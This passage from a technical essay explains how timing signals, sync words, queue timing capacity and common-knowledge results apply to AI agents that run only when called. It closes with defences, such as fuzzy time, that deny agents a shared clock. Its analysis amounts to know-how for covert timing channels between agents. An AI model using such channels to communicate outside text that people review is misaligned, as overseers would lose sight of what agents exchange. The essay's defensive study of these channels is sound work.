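The receiver gets 10011. By the last row its clock is 22.5 nanoseconds ahead, but this doesn't matter, because the receiver measures from the latest mid-bit change, so each measurement is off by at most 5 nanoseconds. The clock could run up to 25% slow or 50% fast. The limits are the same for the pump's code, since both codes distinguish one interval from another twice as long, with a threshold halfway between. The pump's signal is also self-clocking, because each pulse starts a new measurement and drift never builds up over a long message.

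If a receiver restarts completely at every change, a late change also delays the start of its next measurement. Many receivers instead predict when the next mid-bit change will come, and correct the prediction by only a fraction $g$ of the error they find. With $g = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the jitter in the predictions falls to about 58% of the jitter in a single change. But the 5% clock error now leaves the predictions $5/g = 10$ nanoseconds off instead of 5. A receiver can remove this offset by also adjusting its clock's speed.

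Manchester coding uses up to two voltage changes per bit, so it takes twice the bandwidth of the simple code. During a run of 1s the voltage changes every 50 nanoseconds, so a receiver that joins in the middle can't distinguish mid-bit changes from boundary changes, and might read all 0s. The first gap of 100 nanoseconds between changes resolves the ambiguity, because only a boundary can lack a change. The receiver can then identify where each bit begins, but not which bit is the first of the message.

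### Finding where a message starts

The panel had this problem when somebody switched it on one gap late and it read short-long-short-short as long-short-short-short. The usual solution is a sync word, which Open Research Institute's *Opulent Voice Sync Word Study* (2025) describes as a bit pattern, known in advance, that marks the beginning of a block of data, or frame. The receiver compares the incoming bits with the pattern at every position and looks for a strong match.

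A good sync word matches well only when the alignment is exact. The pattern 1110010, a Barker sequence, is a standard example. A position's score is the number of bits that agree with the pattern minus the number that don't. The correct position scores 7. If the pattern is compared with a shifted copy of itself, the overlapping bits score 0 or −1, whatever the shift. The pattern 1111111 also scores 7 at the correct position, but it scores 6 when it is off by one, so a single misread bit could put the start in the wrong place.

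Ordinary data can also match the sync word by chance. Seven random bits match it one time in 128, so a thousand bits of data contain about eight false matches. If the sync word recurs at a fixed spacing, the receiver can wait for several matches in a row at that spacing. The chance that random data match at the same place in three successive frames is about one in two million.

On a noisy line, the receiver gets voltages instead of clean bits. *Optimal Sequential Frame Synchronization* (Chandar, Tchamkerten and Wornell, 2007) recounts the solution that Massey published in 1972. He assumed that random data surround the sync word, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that the receiver has recorded a stretch of signal that definitely contains the word. The best choice is then the position where the correlation (the score above, with measured voltages in place of bits) plus a correction term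 is highest.

The correction is necessary because strong voltages can score highly even when they don't fit the pattern. Take the pattern high-low-high, where a normal high is +1 and a normal low is −1. The readings 0.9, −1.1 and 1.0 fit it well and score 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.0 = 3.0. The readings 1.8, 0.3 and 1.7 look more like high-high-high, but they score 1.8 − 0.3 + 1.7 = 3.2. When there is little noise, the correction amounts to subtracting the sizes of the readings from the score. The first set then scores 0 and the second −0.6, so the receiver picks the first.

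In Massey's problem, data come before and after the sync word. *On Synchronization for Burst Transmission* (Vinck and van Wijngaarden, 1997) extended his rule to messages that arrive after a period of idle transmission or noise. This case is closer to that of agents that exchange messages only occasionally.

### How uncertain the start can be

The longer a receiver waits for a message, the more likely it is to mistake noise for that message. Tchamkerten, Chandar and Wornell (2007), in *Communication under Strong Asynchronism*, worked out how long the wait can be. In their model, time consists of equal slots. The sender transmits one message of $N$ symbols, which is equally likely to start in any of $A$ slots. The receiver knows $A$ but not the starting slot, gets only noise before and after the message, and can't reply to the sender.

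They proved that the chance of an error can shrink to zero as messages get longer, provided that $A$ grows more slowly than $e^{\alpha N}$, where

$$\alpha = \max_x \sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid \star)}.$$

Here $Q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the receiver gets $y$ when the sender transmits $x$, and $\star$ stands for an idle sender. The synchronization threshold $\alpha$ measures how different the most distinctive symbol looks from idle noise.

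In a simple case, the receiver reads high or low at random while the sender is idle, and reads the message itself without errors. Then $\alpha = \ln 2$ and $e^{\alpha N} = 2^N$, because random readings match a particular pattern of $N$ symbols with probability $1/2^N$. On average, $A$ possible positions therefore contain about $A/2^N$ false matches. A week has 604,800 one-second slots, so a pattern of 20 symbols would produce about 0.6 false matches a week, which is too many. With 30 symbols, the chance of even one in a week is about 1 in 1,800.

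Because the limit grows exponentially, slightly longer patterns allow vastly more uncertainty. The waiting time at which one false match becomes likely is 12 days for 20 symbols and 35,000 years for 40. Reading errors reduce this sharply. If the receiver misreads 10% of the message's symbols, $\alpha$ falls from 0.69 to 0.37, and 40 symbols cover about a month. (The theorem concerns very long messages, so this last figure is only a rough guide.)

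*Asynchronous Communication* (2011), a later paper on the same model, states that if $A$ grows faster than the limit allows, the maximum probability of error tends to one, whatever code the sender uses. Chandar and colleagues found the same threshold for a receiver that only has to locate a sync pattern. Below the threshold, a receiver can locate the pattern exactly, as soon as it ends, but above it even a receiver that searches a complete recording afterwards will almost certainly pick the wrong place.

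To achieve this, Chandar and colleagues build the pattern mostly from repetitions of the most distinctive symbol. A pattern of only that symbol would fail as 1111111 does, because it looks almost the same when shifted by one place. They therefore mix in a small proportion of idle symbols so that every shifted copy looks clearly different.

The threshold can also be infinite, when some symbol produces a reading that never occurs while the sender is idle. This is true of the pump's wire if it never produces stray pulses. The first pulse then marks the start no matter how long the panel has waited, provided somebody switched the panel on before that pulse arrived.

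On a noisy line, the two parties need some agreement about time. Chandar and colleagues point out that the problem is ill-posed if $A$ has no upper limit, because a long enough wait can make any receiver's chance of picking the wrong place arbitrarily large. But the agreement can be very coarse. If a pattern of 30 symbols arrives without errors, the parties need to know only that the message will start some time this week. The uncertainty doesn't have to slow them down much either. Tchamkerten and colleagues showed that any rate below the channel's normal capacity (the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible) is still achievable with an exponentially large window, though the window may have to be smaller.

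### Lost and extra pulses

A late pulse makes the gap before it longer and the gap after it shorter by the same amount, so the panel misreads at most two gaps and often misreads neither.

A missing pulse can have a much larger effect, because it can shift where the panel starts every later word. Suppose the controller repeats short-long-short-short, with pulses at 0, 2, 6, 8 and 10 seconds for the first word. If the pulse at 8 seconds never arrives, the last two short gaps merge into a four-second gap, which looks like an ordinary long one. The panel reads short-long-long and takes the first gap of the next word as the fourth. It then starts every later word one gap late and reads it as long-short-short-short. An extra pulse in the middle of a long gap splits it into two short ones, so the panel starts every later word one gap early.

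Information theorists study a simplified version of this problem called the deletion channel, which drops each bit with probability $d$ and doesn't mark the gap. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit*, gives the example of 101100 losing its second and fifth bits. The receiver gets 1110. If the channel had marked the gaps, the receiver would have gotten 1?11?0 and known the original position of every surviving bit.

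Losses that leave a mark are called erasures, and the capacity of a channel with erasures is simply $1-d$ bits per transmitted bit. For deletions, nobody has found an exact formula. Dobrushin proved in 1967 that the capacity is

$$C(d) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\max\, I(X^n; Y),$$

where $I$ is the information that the output $Y$ gives about an input $X^n$ of $n$ bits, and the maximum covers every way of choosing the input. For a channel that keeps bits in their places, the sender can work out the best choice for a single bit. With deletions, one lost bit changes where all the later bits seem to belong, so this shortcut doesn't work. Cheraghchi and Ribeiro (2019), in *An Overview of Capacity Results for Synchronization Channels*, a survey that follows one by Mitzenmacher from 2009, report that the exact capacity is unknown even for channels that only repeat bits and never lose any.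 A receiver with a fast clock makes that kind of error on a plain wire.

Papailiopoulos has narrowed the capacity of the deletion channel to a small range. The table compares his bounds with the standard formulas for erasures and flipped bits.

| Chance of an error per bit | Marked loss (erasure) | Unmarked loss (deletion) | Wrong value (flip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.566–0.573 | 0.531 |
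| 30% | 0.700 | 0.239–0.251 | 0.119 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.114–0.131 | 0 |

The bounds come from a computer-assisted preprint. Language-model agents produced most of its arguments and text under the author's direction. The programs and data are public, but the result is only weeks old. Older published bounds are wider, but they still put the capacity at 10% deletions below 0.68, compared with 0.9 for erasures.

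At 10%, then, not knowing where the losses occurred reduces capacity by more than three times as much as the losses themselves. The last column shows that flips are more harmful than deletions with the best possible code, and Cheraghchi and Ribeiro also say that flips are harder to decode. A lost event is still worse than a wrong one for simple receivers like the panel, which identify each gap by its position. One flipped gap spoils one word, while one lost pulse spoils every word until something restores the alignment. Codes that avoid this are also harder to find. Cheraghchi and Ribeiro note that random codes, which work very well against flips and erasures, generally perform badly against deletions. Papailiopoulos's bounds don't come with an efficient code either.

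A simple receiver can limit the damage by looking for a sync word at the start of every frame, so that a lost pulse spoils only the rest of that frame. With an ideal code, such markers would add little capacity. If the receiver knew where every block of $n$ bits ended, the capacity would rise by at most $\log_2(n+1)/n$ bits per bit sent, according to a bound that Cheraghchi and Ribeiro credit to Dobrushin. That is 0.07 bits for blocks of 100 and 0.01 for blocks of 1,000. The receiver would learn only how many bits of each block survived, and a number between 0 and $n$ takes at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits to state.

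### Timing through a queue

The jitter so far has been independent of the signal. In a queue it isn't, because a pulse that arrives while the server is busy has to wait for the pulses ahead of it. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information can get through such a queue when all of it is in the timing. The model depends on several assumptions:

- One server handles the packets in the order they arrive, and the queue starts empty.
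- The service times are independent and follow the same distribution, with an average of $1/\mu$.
- The sender controls exactly when packets arrive, nobody else uses the queue, and the receiver sees exactly when they leave.
- The sender can use very long codes.

The result is easiest to derive if the sender can also see each packet leave, and sends the next one only after that. Let $W$ be the time the server stands idle before a packet arrives, and $S$ the packet's service time. The receiver sees a gap of $W + S$ between departures. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2017), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, restate the capacity in this case, for an average of $\lambda$ departures per second, as

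$$C(\lambda) = \lambda \max_W I(W;\,W+S) = \lambda \max_W\,[\,h(W+S) - h(S)\,],$$

where $h$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose the service times are exponential, meaning that a service in progress is equally likely to finish in the next second however long it has already taken. Among positive random quantities with average $m$, the exponential distribution has the highest entropy, $1 + \ln m$. The gaps have average $1/\lambda$, and the sender can choose $W$ so that they are exponential too. The difference between the entropies is then $\ln(1/\lambda) - \ln(1/\mu)$, so

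$$C(\lambda) = \lambda \ln\frac{\mu}{\lambda}.$$

This is largest at $\lambda = \mu/e$, where it equals $\mu/e$ nats per second, or $0.53\mu$ bits per second. Anantharam and Verdú proved that the capacity is the same when the sender can't see the departures.

With an average service time of one second, the sender conveys the most information per second at a rate of one packet every 2.7 seconds. Each packet then conveys 1.44 bits, or 0.53 bits per second, and the server is idle 63% of the time. A slower rate sends too few packets, while a faster one makes more packets wait, so the gaps between departures increasingly reflect the service times instead of the message.

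*Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2006) shows that, when service times are exponential, the receiver decodes best by rejecting any message that would have a packet leaving before it arrived, then picking the remaining message that leaves the server idle the longest. Suppose packets leave at 1 and 5 seconds. One possible message has arrivals at 0 and 4 seconds, and another has arrivals at 0 and 2. The server would be busy for two seconds under the first message and four under the second, so the receiver picks the first. If the second packet had left at 3 seconds, only the second message would be possible.

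Exponential service is the worst case for a given average service time, so any other distribution with the same average allows at least 0.53 bits per average service time, under the same assumptions. In a 1994 paper, Anantharam and Verdú compared the role of exponential service in queues to that of Gaussian noise in ordinary channels. Aptel and Tchamkerten showed that the sender does gain from seeing the departures with some distributions, such as service times spread evenly between zero and one second.

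A hosted language model breaks most of these assumptions. Other customers share it, it handles many calls at once, and its delays may stay high for a while after they rise. More servers can raise the capacity. Sundaresan and Verdú found higher achievable rates for small groups of servers, although they could not determine the exact capacity. With unlimited servers, the capacity has no upper limit because the sender can release packets in large batches. Half a bit per service time is therefore a benchmark for a single queue that meets the assumptions, and it can't be used to predict how well a particular model service would preserve timing.

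### Order without duration

A signal that uses only the order of events, like the one from the two float switches, doesn't require measuring durations, and variable delays harm it only if one event overtakes another. If two events leave two seconds apart, and their arrival errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds as before, they arrive in the wrong order about once in 5,000 times. If they leave four seconds apart, this happens about once in a trillion times. The true rates would be higher because real delays produce more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. The sender can always compensate by waiting longer, and it doesn't need an accurate clock to do so because the wait only has to be long enough.

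Random service times in a queue can limit a timing signal to about half a bit per average service time. They don't affect a signal based on packet order if the queue serves packets in the order they arrive, because no packet can overtake another.

With more events, order can convey more than it does with the float switches. Ten distinguishable events that each happen once have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to convey 21.8 bits. If the sender could repeat events, a sequence of ten could convey 33.2 bits, but using each event exactly once helps when the receiver misses one. The receiver can tell from the other nine which event is missing, and there are only ten possible positions for it.

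## Does running only when called rule out a common reference?

Codes based on gaps or on order can survive irregular delays that are small compared with the signal. Agents that run only when called face a more basic objection, according to which no code would help them:

1. An agent acts only when a message, a tool result or a schedule calls it.
2. Nothing limits how long it may wait for that call.
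3. Two agents have a common reference only if both know that they agree on it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end.
4. No exchange of messages can produce such knowledge when delays have no limit, so the agents cannot have a common reference.

The last step rests on a theorem whose proof doesn't depend on agents waiting to be called. But a receiver can read a timing signal with far less shared knowledge than this, and the software around an agent can often limit the delay.

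### The coordinated attack problem

The theorem is best known through a story that Jim Gray, a database researcher, introduced in 1978. Halpern and Moses retell it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Two divisions of an army wait on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may get lost or be captured. The generals can't agree to attack, even though the messenger gets through every time that night.

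Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A can't attack yet, because A doesn't know that it arrived and B wouldn't attack without it. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. When A receives it, A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A again doesn't know whether the latest message arrived.

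A cleverer exchange would not help. Suppose some plan works, and consider the case where it leads to an attack after the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The attack then happens with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. Only a plan that needs no messages could work, and the generals had no such plan when the night began.

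The same proof applies to two machines, connected only by an unreliable wire, that control valves at opposite ends of a pipe that bursts if only one valve opens.

Halpern and Moses explained the result in terms of what the generals know. Write $E\varphi$ for "everyone knows $\varphi$", $E^2\varphi$ for "everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$", and so on. Common knowledge of $\varphi$ is then

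$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

"Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment" proves that under any plan that works, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of one general knowing what the other knows, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. If messages can get lost, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. The same is true if every message arrives but may take any length of time, and the argument about agents relies on this result.

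Most tasks need only a few levels. The panel can read a pulse without the controller knowing that it has, and a controller that resends a pulse until it gets an acknowledgement needs only one more level. Only the valves, which must open together or not at all, need every level. The impossibility argument wrongly assumes that the display panel does too.

The theorem also covers only knowledge that agents gain through messages. Halpern and Moses note that machines can have common knowledge of whatever their designers built into all of them before they joined the system. The three-second threshold in the pump's code could be common knowledge in this way. If all the machines can read one global clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, even if no machine sends a message.

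### Why a small uncertainty is enough

Guaranteed delivery within a fraction of a second does not solve the generals' problem either. Halpern and Moses show this with two machines called R2 and D2, but the same argument applies to the controller and the panel. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly $\varepsilon = 0.2$ seconds, and both machines know this. The controller sends a pulse at noon, and the pulse doesn't include the time.

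The controller can't be sure that the panel has the pulse until 0.2 seconds past noon. The panel can't tell whether the pulse took 0.2 seconds or no time. If it took no time, the controller still has to wait 0.2 seconds to be sure of delivery, so the panel must wait 0.2 seconds after receiving the pulse before it knows that the controller is sure. But the controller doesn't know when the panel's wait began. It may have begun at 0.2 seconds past noon and ended at 0.4. So the controller doesn't know until 0.4 seconds past noon that the panel knows that the controller knows that the panel has the pulse.

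Each further round of "knows that the other knows" takes another 0.2 seconds by the same reasoning. If $K_C$ means "the controller knows that" and $K_P$ means "the panel knows that", then

$$(K_C K_P)^k\,(\text{the controller sent the pulse})$$

becomes true $k\varepsilon$ seconds after the pulse leaves, and no sooner. After a minute, the machines have 300 rounds of this. Common knowledge would take infinitely many, so they never reach it. As Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, point out, this remains true even if every message arrives within a nanosecond.

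Delay causes the problem only when its length can vary and the machines have no shared clock. If every pulse took exactly 0.2 seconds, the pulse would be common knowledge at 0.2 seconds past noon. With a shared clock, the controller could send the message "I am sending this at noon". At 0.2 seconds past noon, both machines would know that the message must have arrived, and that the other machine knew it too.

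In both of these cases, the two machines' knowledge changes at the same moment. It has to, because each machine must know that the other knows. The real obstacle is making this change simultaneously, not the need for infinitely many levels of knowledge. Fagin and colleagues cite a proof that machines with finitely many possible states need only finitely many levels. Such machines still can't reach common knowledge, because they can't make the change simultaneously.

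No practical system can guarantee perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses proved that if it is even slightly uncertain when each machine starts and how long messages take, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge. They add that this applies to people too, because some listeners take slightly longer than others to understand a public announcement.

The theorem weakens the argument about agents because it also covers computers that run continuously and keep excellent time, and even two people with wristwatches. If a common reference required common knowledge, nobody could ever establish one, and it would make no difference whether an agent ran all the time or only when called.

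### Weaker kinds of agreement

People and machines do coordinate, so they must manage with less. Halpern and Moses defined several weaker states, which they derived from one feature of common knowledge. When a group has common knowledge of $\varphi$, everyone knows $\varphi$ and also knows that the group is in this very state. Common knowledge is therefore the weakest state $X$ for which

$$X \equiv E(\varphi \wedge X).$$

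If "everyone knows" is replaced by something easier to achieve, the same equation defines an easier kind of agreement.

The change that matters most for timing replaces "everyone knows now" with "everyone knows within some interval of $\varepsilon$ seconds". Agents need this weaker form, called $\varepsilon$-common knowledge, to act at most $\varepsilon$ seconds apart. Suppose the controller and the panel always detect a dip in the mains voltage within a second of each other. When the panel detects a dip, it knows that the controller has detected it or will within a second, and that the controller can reason the same way.

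Messages can achieve the same thing if they always arrive within $\varepsilon$ seconds. In Fagin and colleagues' plan for the generals, A sends the message "attack" and attacks immediately, and B attacks on receiving it. Neither general waits for an acknowledgement, and the two attacks start at most $\varepsilon$ seconds apart.

If every message arrives but may take any length of time, agents can reach only eventual common knowledge, where everyone finds out sooner or later. That is enough if a manufacturer sends a new threshold to its display panels and needs only that every panel eventually adopts it once any of them has. But it isn't enough for valves that have to open within a minute of each other. Halpern and Moses proved that without a limit on delays, messages can't guarantee that agents will act within any fixed interval of each other. If messages can get lost for good, the agents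 can't even guarantee that when one acts, the other eventually will.

Agreement can also refer to clock readings. A fact is timestamped common knowledge, with timestamp $T$, if each agent knows it when its *own* clock reads $T$, and knows that the same is true of the others. Suppose that messages arrive within $\varepsilon = 30$ seconds and that the two clocks never differ by more than $\delta = 1$ second. At 3:00:00 by its own clock, the controller sends the message "open your valve at 3:00:31". This time comes from the formula

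$$T = t_{\text{sent}} + \varepsilon + \delta.$$

The panel receives the message by 3:00:31 on its own clock, even with the longest possible delay and its clock as far ahead as possible. Each machine opens its valve when its own clock reads 3:00:31, so the valves open at most a second apart, even if the message took thirty seconds to arrive.

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks. Halpern and Moses showed that if the clocks always agree exactly, it is the same as full common knowledge. If they stay within a second of each other, it gives agreement within a second, and if each clock is only guaranteed to read $T$ at some point, it gives eventual agreement. The "clock" can also be a count of rounds. An orchestrator can make a fact timestamped common knowledge "at the end of round 12", even when the agents finish that round minutes apart. Agents that run only when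 called can reach this kind of agreement as easily as any others.

The timing limits can differ between pairs of agents. Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, give the example of a car wash run by robots. One robot takes 4 minutes to wash the left side of a car, an older one takes 6 minutes to wash the right side, and a third dries the car. Drying can't start until both sides are clean, but it must start within 5 minutes of the first side being finished, or water stains may form. The left-hand robot can therefore start up to 3 minutes before the right-hand one or up to 7 minutes after it. Gonczarowski and Moses worked out what each robot has to know about the others before it can safely start.

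### Processes that move only when a message arrives

Most of the machines discussed so far could read a clock at any time, so agents that run only when called need to be considered separately. In *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality*, Dan, Manohar and Moses (2017) studied processes that have no clocks or timers and act only when they receive a message, which is close to how these agents run. The processes also know the minimum time $L$ and maximum time $U$ that a message can take on each link.

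In the simplest case, process C sends messages to A and B at the same moment. The message to A takes at most 4 minutes, and the message to B takes at least 10. Suppose that A opens a drain valve when its message arrives, and B starts a pump when its own arrives. A acts no later than minute 4 and B no earlier than minute 10, so the pump starts at least 6 minutes after the valve opens. In general, B acts at least $x$ minutes after A if

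$$L_{CB} \ge U_{CA} + x.$$

A and B exchange no messages, and neither of them could measure six minutes.

If the pump had to start at least 8 minutes after the valve opened, B could not just wait two more minutes, because it has nothing to measure them with. But it could send a message to another process and start the pump when the reply came. If the message and the reply each take at least one minute, the chain from C through B and back to B takes at least 12 minutes, so the pump starts at least 12 − 4 = 8 minutes after the valve opens.

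A process can build a clock by repeating this trick. *Network Synchronization* (2021), a draft textbook chapter, includes an exercise in which two machines pass a message back and forth. If each trip takes between $d-u$ and $d$ seconds, counting the trips gives a clock that runs between 1 and $1 + u/(d-u)$ times the correct speed. With trips of 9 to 10 seconds, the clock is at most 11% fast. With trips of 6.5 to 450 seconds, the range that Bian and colleagues measured for the most erratic model in their study, it could run at up to 69 times the correct speed.

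A process without a timer can read the pump's code if something else calls it regularly. Suppose the panel can't measure time but also receives a tick every 0.45 to 0.55 seconds. If the pulses arrive without jitter, the panel counts between 3 and 5 ticks in a two-second gap and between 7 and 9 in a four-second gap, so it can treat any gap with more than six ticks as long. The panel runs only when a pulse or a tick arrives, and it uses the ticks as its reference clock.

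### The zigzag

In the example of the valve and the pump, one process sent both messages. Dan and colleagues found that timing guarantees can also arise between processes that react to different senders. Suppose that C sends messages to A and D at one moment, and that E independently sends messages to B and D at another. A and B act as soon as their messages arrive. D happens to receive C's message before E's. The links have these limits:

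| Link | Limit on the delay |
|---|---|
| C to A | at most 4 minutes |
| C to D | at least 9 minutes |
| E to D | at most 5 minutes |
| E to B | at least 8 minutes |

Count the minutes from when C sends its messages. A acts by minute 4. C's message reaches D at minute 9 or later, and E's message reaches D later still. Since E's message took at most 5 minutes, E must have sent it after minute 4. The copy to B takes at least 8 minutes, so it arrives after minute 12. B therefore acts more than 8 minutes after A, although they heard from different senders. In symbols,

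$$t_B > t_A - U_{CA} + L_{CD} - U_{ED} + L_{EB},$$

and with these numbers the last four terms add up to −4 + 9 − 5 + 8 = 8.

On a diagram with a line for each process, the messages used in this reasoning form a zigzag, which can have any number of turns. Dan and colleagues proved that, in their model, every guaranteed minimum time between two events comes from such a pattern. The case where C sends both messages is a zigzag without a turn.

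The pattern can exist without B knowing about it. If B receives only E's message, it can't rule out that C has not sent anything yet and that A will not act for hours. B has to learn that E also sent a message to D, which E can mention in its message, and that D heard from C before it heard from E, which D can report. Once B has both messages, it can act knowing that A acted more than 8 minutes before E's message arrived. For longer zigzags, B also needs to learn the order of arrival at every turn, directly or through other processes. Dan and colleagues proved that this knowledge is necessary and sufficient when every process, on receiving a message, immediately sends everything it knows to all its neighbours. Agents that forward their whole conversation with each message come fairly close to doing so.

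The guarantees depend on the minimum delays as well as the maximum ones. If every minimum in the table were zero, the sum would be −9, which guarantees only that B doesn't act more than 9 minutes before A. *Network Synchronization* similarly notes that a maximum delay alone is of no use to machines that cannot measure time. The software around an agent can easily enforce a minimum delay by holding back each message for ten minutes, but a maximum is difficult to guarantee because it depends on whoever runs the model.

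### With and without a limit on delays

Theorists often assume either that all machines proceed in lockstep or that nothing is known about how long anything takes. *Network Synchronization* describes a case between these, where delays have a known limit and each machine has an imperfect clock. In another, usually called partial synchrony, a limit exists but is unknown, or it holds only from some unknown moment on.

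For agents, the most important questions are whether message delays have a known limit and whether the surrounding software attaches timestamps. The table assumes that no message gets lost and that, where delays have a known limit, the receiving software has a clock.

| Situation | What a receiver can be sure of | What two agents can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No limit and no timestamps | The order of events along a chain of messages | If one acts, the other eventually will |
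| A known limit | The length of each gap, to within the range of the delays | Acting within that limit of each other |
| Sending times from synchronized clocks, but no limit | The length of each gap, almost exactly, once the messages arrive | If one acts, the other eventually will |
| Sending times from synchronized clocks, and a known limit | The length of each gap, almost exactly, by a known time | Acting within the difference between their clocks |

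#### No limit and no timestamps

If two pulses reach the panel four seconds apart, the controller may have sent them two seconds apart, with the second delayed longer. It may also have sent them an hour apart, with the first delayed for most of that hour. The panel can't tell from the arrival times which happened, so it can't be certain how far apart the pulses were sent. It is left with only the order that logical clocks record. Ben-Zvi (2011) explains in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* that an agent in such a system can learn something new about another's state only through a chain of messages.

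In this situation, the argument for impossibility is largely right about signals that use gaps. But its premise about delays is true of only some systems, and the argument doesn't apply to signals that use order.

#### A known limit

If the shortest and longest possible delays differ by $u$ seconds, a measured gap is wrong by at most $u$. A receiver with a threshold halfway between two gap lengths never confuses them if the lengths differ by more than $2u$. The pump's gaps differ by two seconds, so its code is reliable if the delays vary by less than one second.

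A much larger range would only make the code slower. Suppose that a model service guaranteed a delay of between 6.5 and 450 seconds. Then $u$ is about 443 seconds and $2u$ is just under 15 minutes, so gaps of 15 and 30 minutes would always be distinguishable. That would be a very slow signal, but an entirely certain one. (The measurements established no such maximum.)

When message delay has a known limit, an agent can also learn from not receiving a message. Ben-Zvi notes more generally that in systems where time passes at the same rate for everyone, an agent can learn from the passage of time as well as from messages. *Network Synchronization* uses this to detect crashed machines. If a message takes at most 30 seconds, a working machine answers a query within 60. A machine whose clock may run 10% fast waits 66 seconds by that clock, after which it can be certain that the other machine has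 stopped. Without a limit on delay, the other machine might just be slow.

When a provider sets no limit on how long a call can take, the software around an agent can impose one by giving up on any call that takes longer than, say, ten minutes. Every successful call then finishes within that limit, but each abandoned call is a lost message. If the sender can't tell which calls succeeded, then for two agents that must act together, the timeout replaces the problem of unlimited delay with the original generals' problem. A timeout can still be worthwhile for a receiver that only wants to read the gaps between pulses, because the receiver can use a sync word to limit the damage from a lost pulse.

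If a limit exists but is unknown, an agent can guess. It might start with a timeout of 10 seconds and double it whenever a reply comes too late. If the true limit is 450 seconds, it needs at most six doublings, to 640 seconds, and after that no reply comes too late. But the agent can't tell when it has reached this point, so it can't promise anyone that it has.

#### Timestamps from the surrounding software

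The receiver can use the sender's timestamps to work out the gaps between messages however late they arrive, but timestamps can't ensure that a message arrives in time to be acted on. If the controller sends "open your valve at 3:00" and there is no limit on how long the message may take, the panel may receive it at 3:05. The timestamp then shows that the message is late, but the panel can no longer open the valve on time. The rule for choosing $T$ therefore needs the maximum delay $\varepsilon$ as well as the clock difference $\delta$.

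Agents also need something to wake them at the agreed time. If a software timer opens the valve directly, nearly all the error comes from the difference between the clocks. If the timer instead calls a model to open the valve, the model's response time adds to the error. GPT-5.2 took 0.93 seconds on average to answer in Norgren's benchmark, so it would open the valve about a second late. With an erratic service, the valve might open minutes late, and the agents would be no better coordinated than if they had just sent each other a message.

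### Certain, probable and good enough

The theorems rule out only guarantees. Halpern and Moses remark that the generals could use a plan under which, if one attacks, the other very probably does too, but they leave the details to the reader. Suppose A sends six messengers and attacks at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger independently has a 10% chance of capture, the chance that all six are captured is one in a million. More messengers would reduce the risk, but never to zero. They would help less if whatever stops one is likely to stop the others, as a cut wire would stop every copy of a message.

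Acknowledgements can change which agent bears the remaining risk, but they can't remove it. Whichever agent sends the last message has to act without knowing whether it arrived. If a mistake would harm one agent much less than the other, that agent should send the last message.

The same is true of delays without a known limit. If 99 calls in 100 finish within a minute, two agents that allow a minute for each message will miss about one appointment in a hundred. The impossibility proof excludes only a method that can never go wrong, so it is also compatible with a misreading rate of a few percent, like those calculated for the pump's code.

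A reference can also be usable without being exact. To test whether small timing differences can safely be ignored, Fagin and colleagues suggest describing the system twice, first as if everything happened in perfect step and then with the real irregularities, and checking whether it still does its job in the second description. In their example, a father repeatedly asks several children the same question, and they have to work out the answer from each other's replies. In the exact version they all hear him at once, while in the realistic version each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and understand him. As long as no child hears another's reply before giving their own, the answers are the same in both versions, so the exact version is good enough. It would not be good enough if the children had to answer at precisely the same instant.

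By this test, clocks that differ by 20 milliseconds are good enough for two valves that have to open within a second of each other, but not for two that have to open within 10 milliseconds of each other.

Halpern and Moses consider a bolder shortcut, where machines act as if they had common knowledge. The sender treats a message as common knowledge once it sends it, and the receiver does so once the message arrives. For up to $\varepsilon$ seconds the sender's assumption is wrong, because the receiver doesn't have the message yet. Databases with copies at several sites work in much the same way. Some sites show a new transaction slightly before others, so two customers can get different answers about the same account until the copies agree. The shortcut is safe if nothing the machines do or observe depends on that brief period, as when an orchestrator makes sure that no agent receives a message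 from a round it hasn't reached. The agents can then act as if they all changed rounds at the same instant, and none of them will ever see evidence that they didn't.

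## How system designers can weaken a shared reference

Software that controls when agents receive messages can give them a shared reference, as an orchestrator does with its rounds, or take one away. In the early 1990s, designers of secure computers worked on removing shared references because a program that handles confidential data can leak the data through timing, even if the system blocks every message the program tries to send. An operator might want to do the same for two agents that should work independently or communicate only in text that people can review.

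In terms of Wray's two clocks, a designer can make the reference clock less accurate, disturb the timing of the signal, or do both.

### Fuzzy time

Hu (1992) describes fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. Digital Equipment Corporation, where Hu worked, built it into the VAX security kernel, which let several virtual machines (simulated computers) run on one VAX computer.

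One channel that worried Hu ran through the memory bus, the connection all the processors use to reach memory. One program could flood the bus with requests or leave it idle, and a program on another processor could detect the difference from how long its own requests took. Gray explains that this channel could carry 1,000 bits per second with signals one millisecond long.

Fuzzy time doesn't change how the bus works. It takes away the accurate clock that the receiving program needs:

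1. The kernel intercepts every event that a program might use as a clock, including timer interrupts, completed disk operations and arriving data.
2. It holds these events and delivers them together at the next tick of a clock with random intervals, which average 20 milliseconds.
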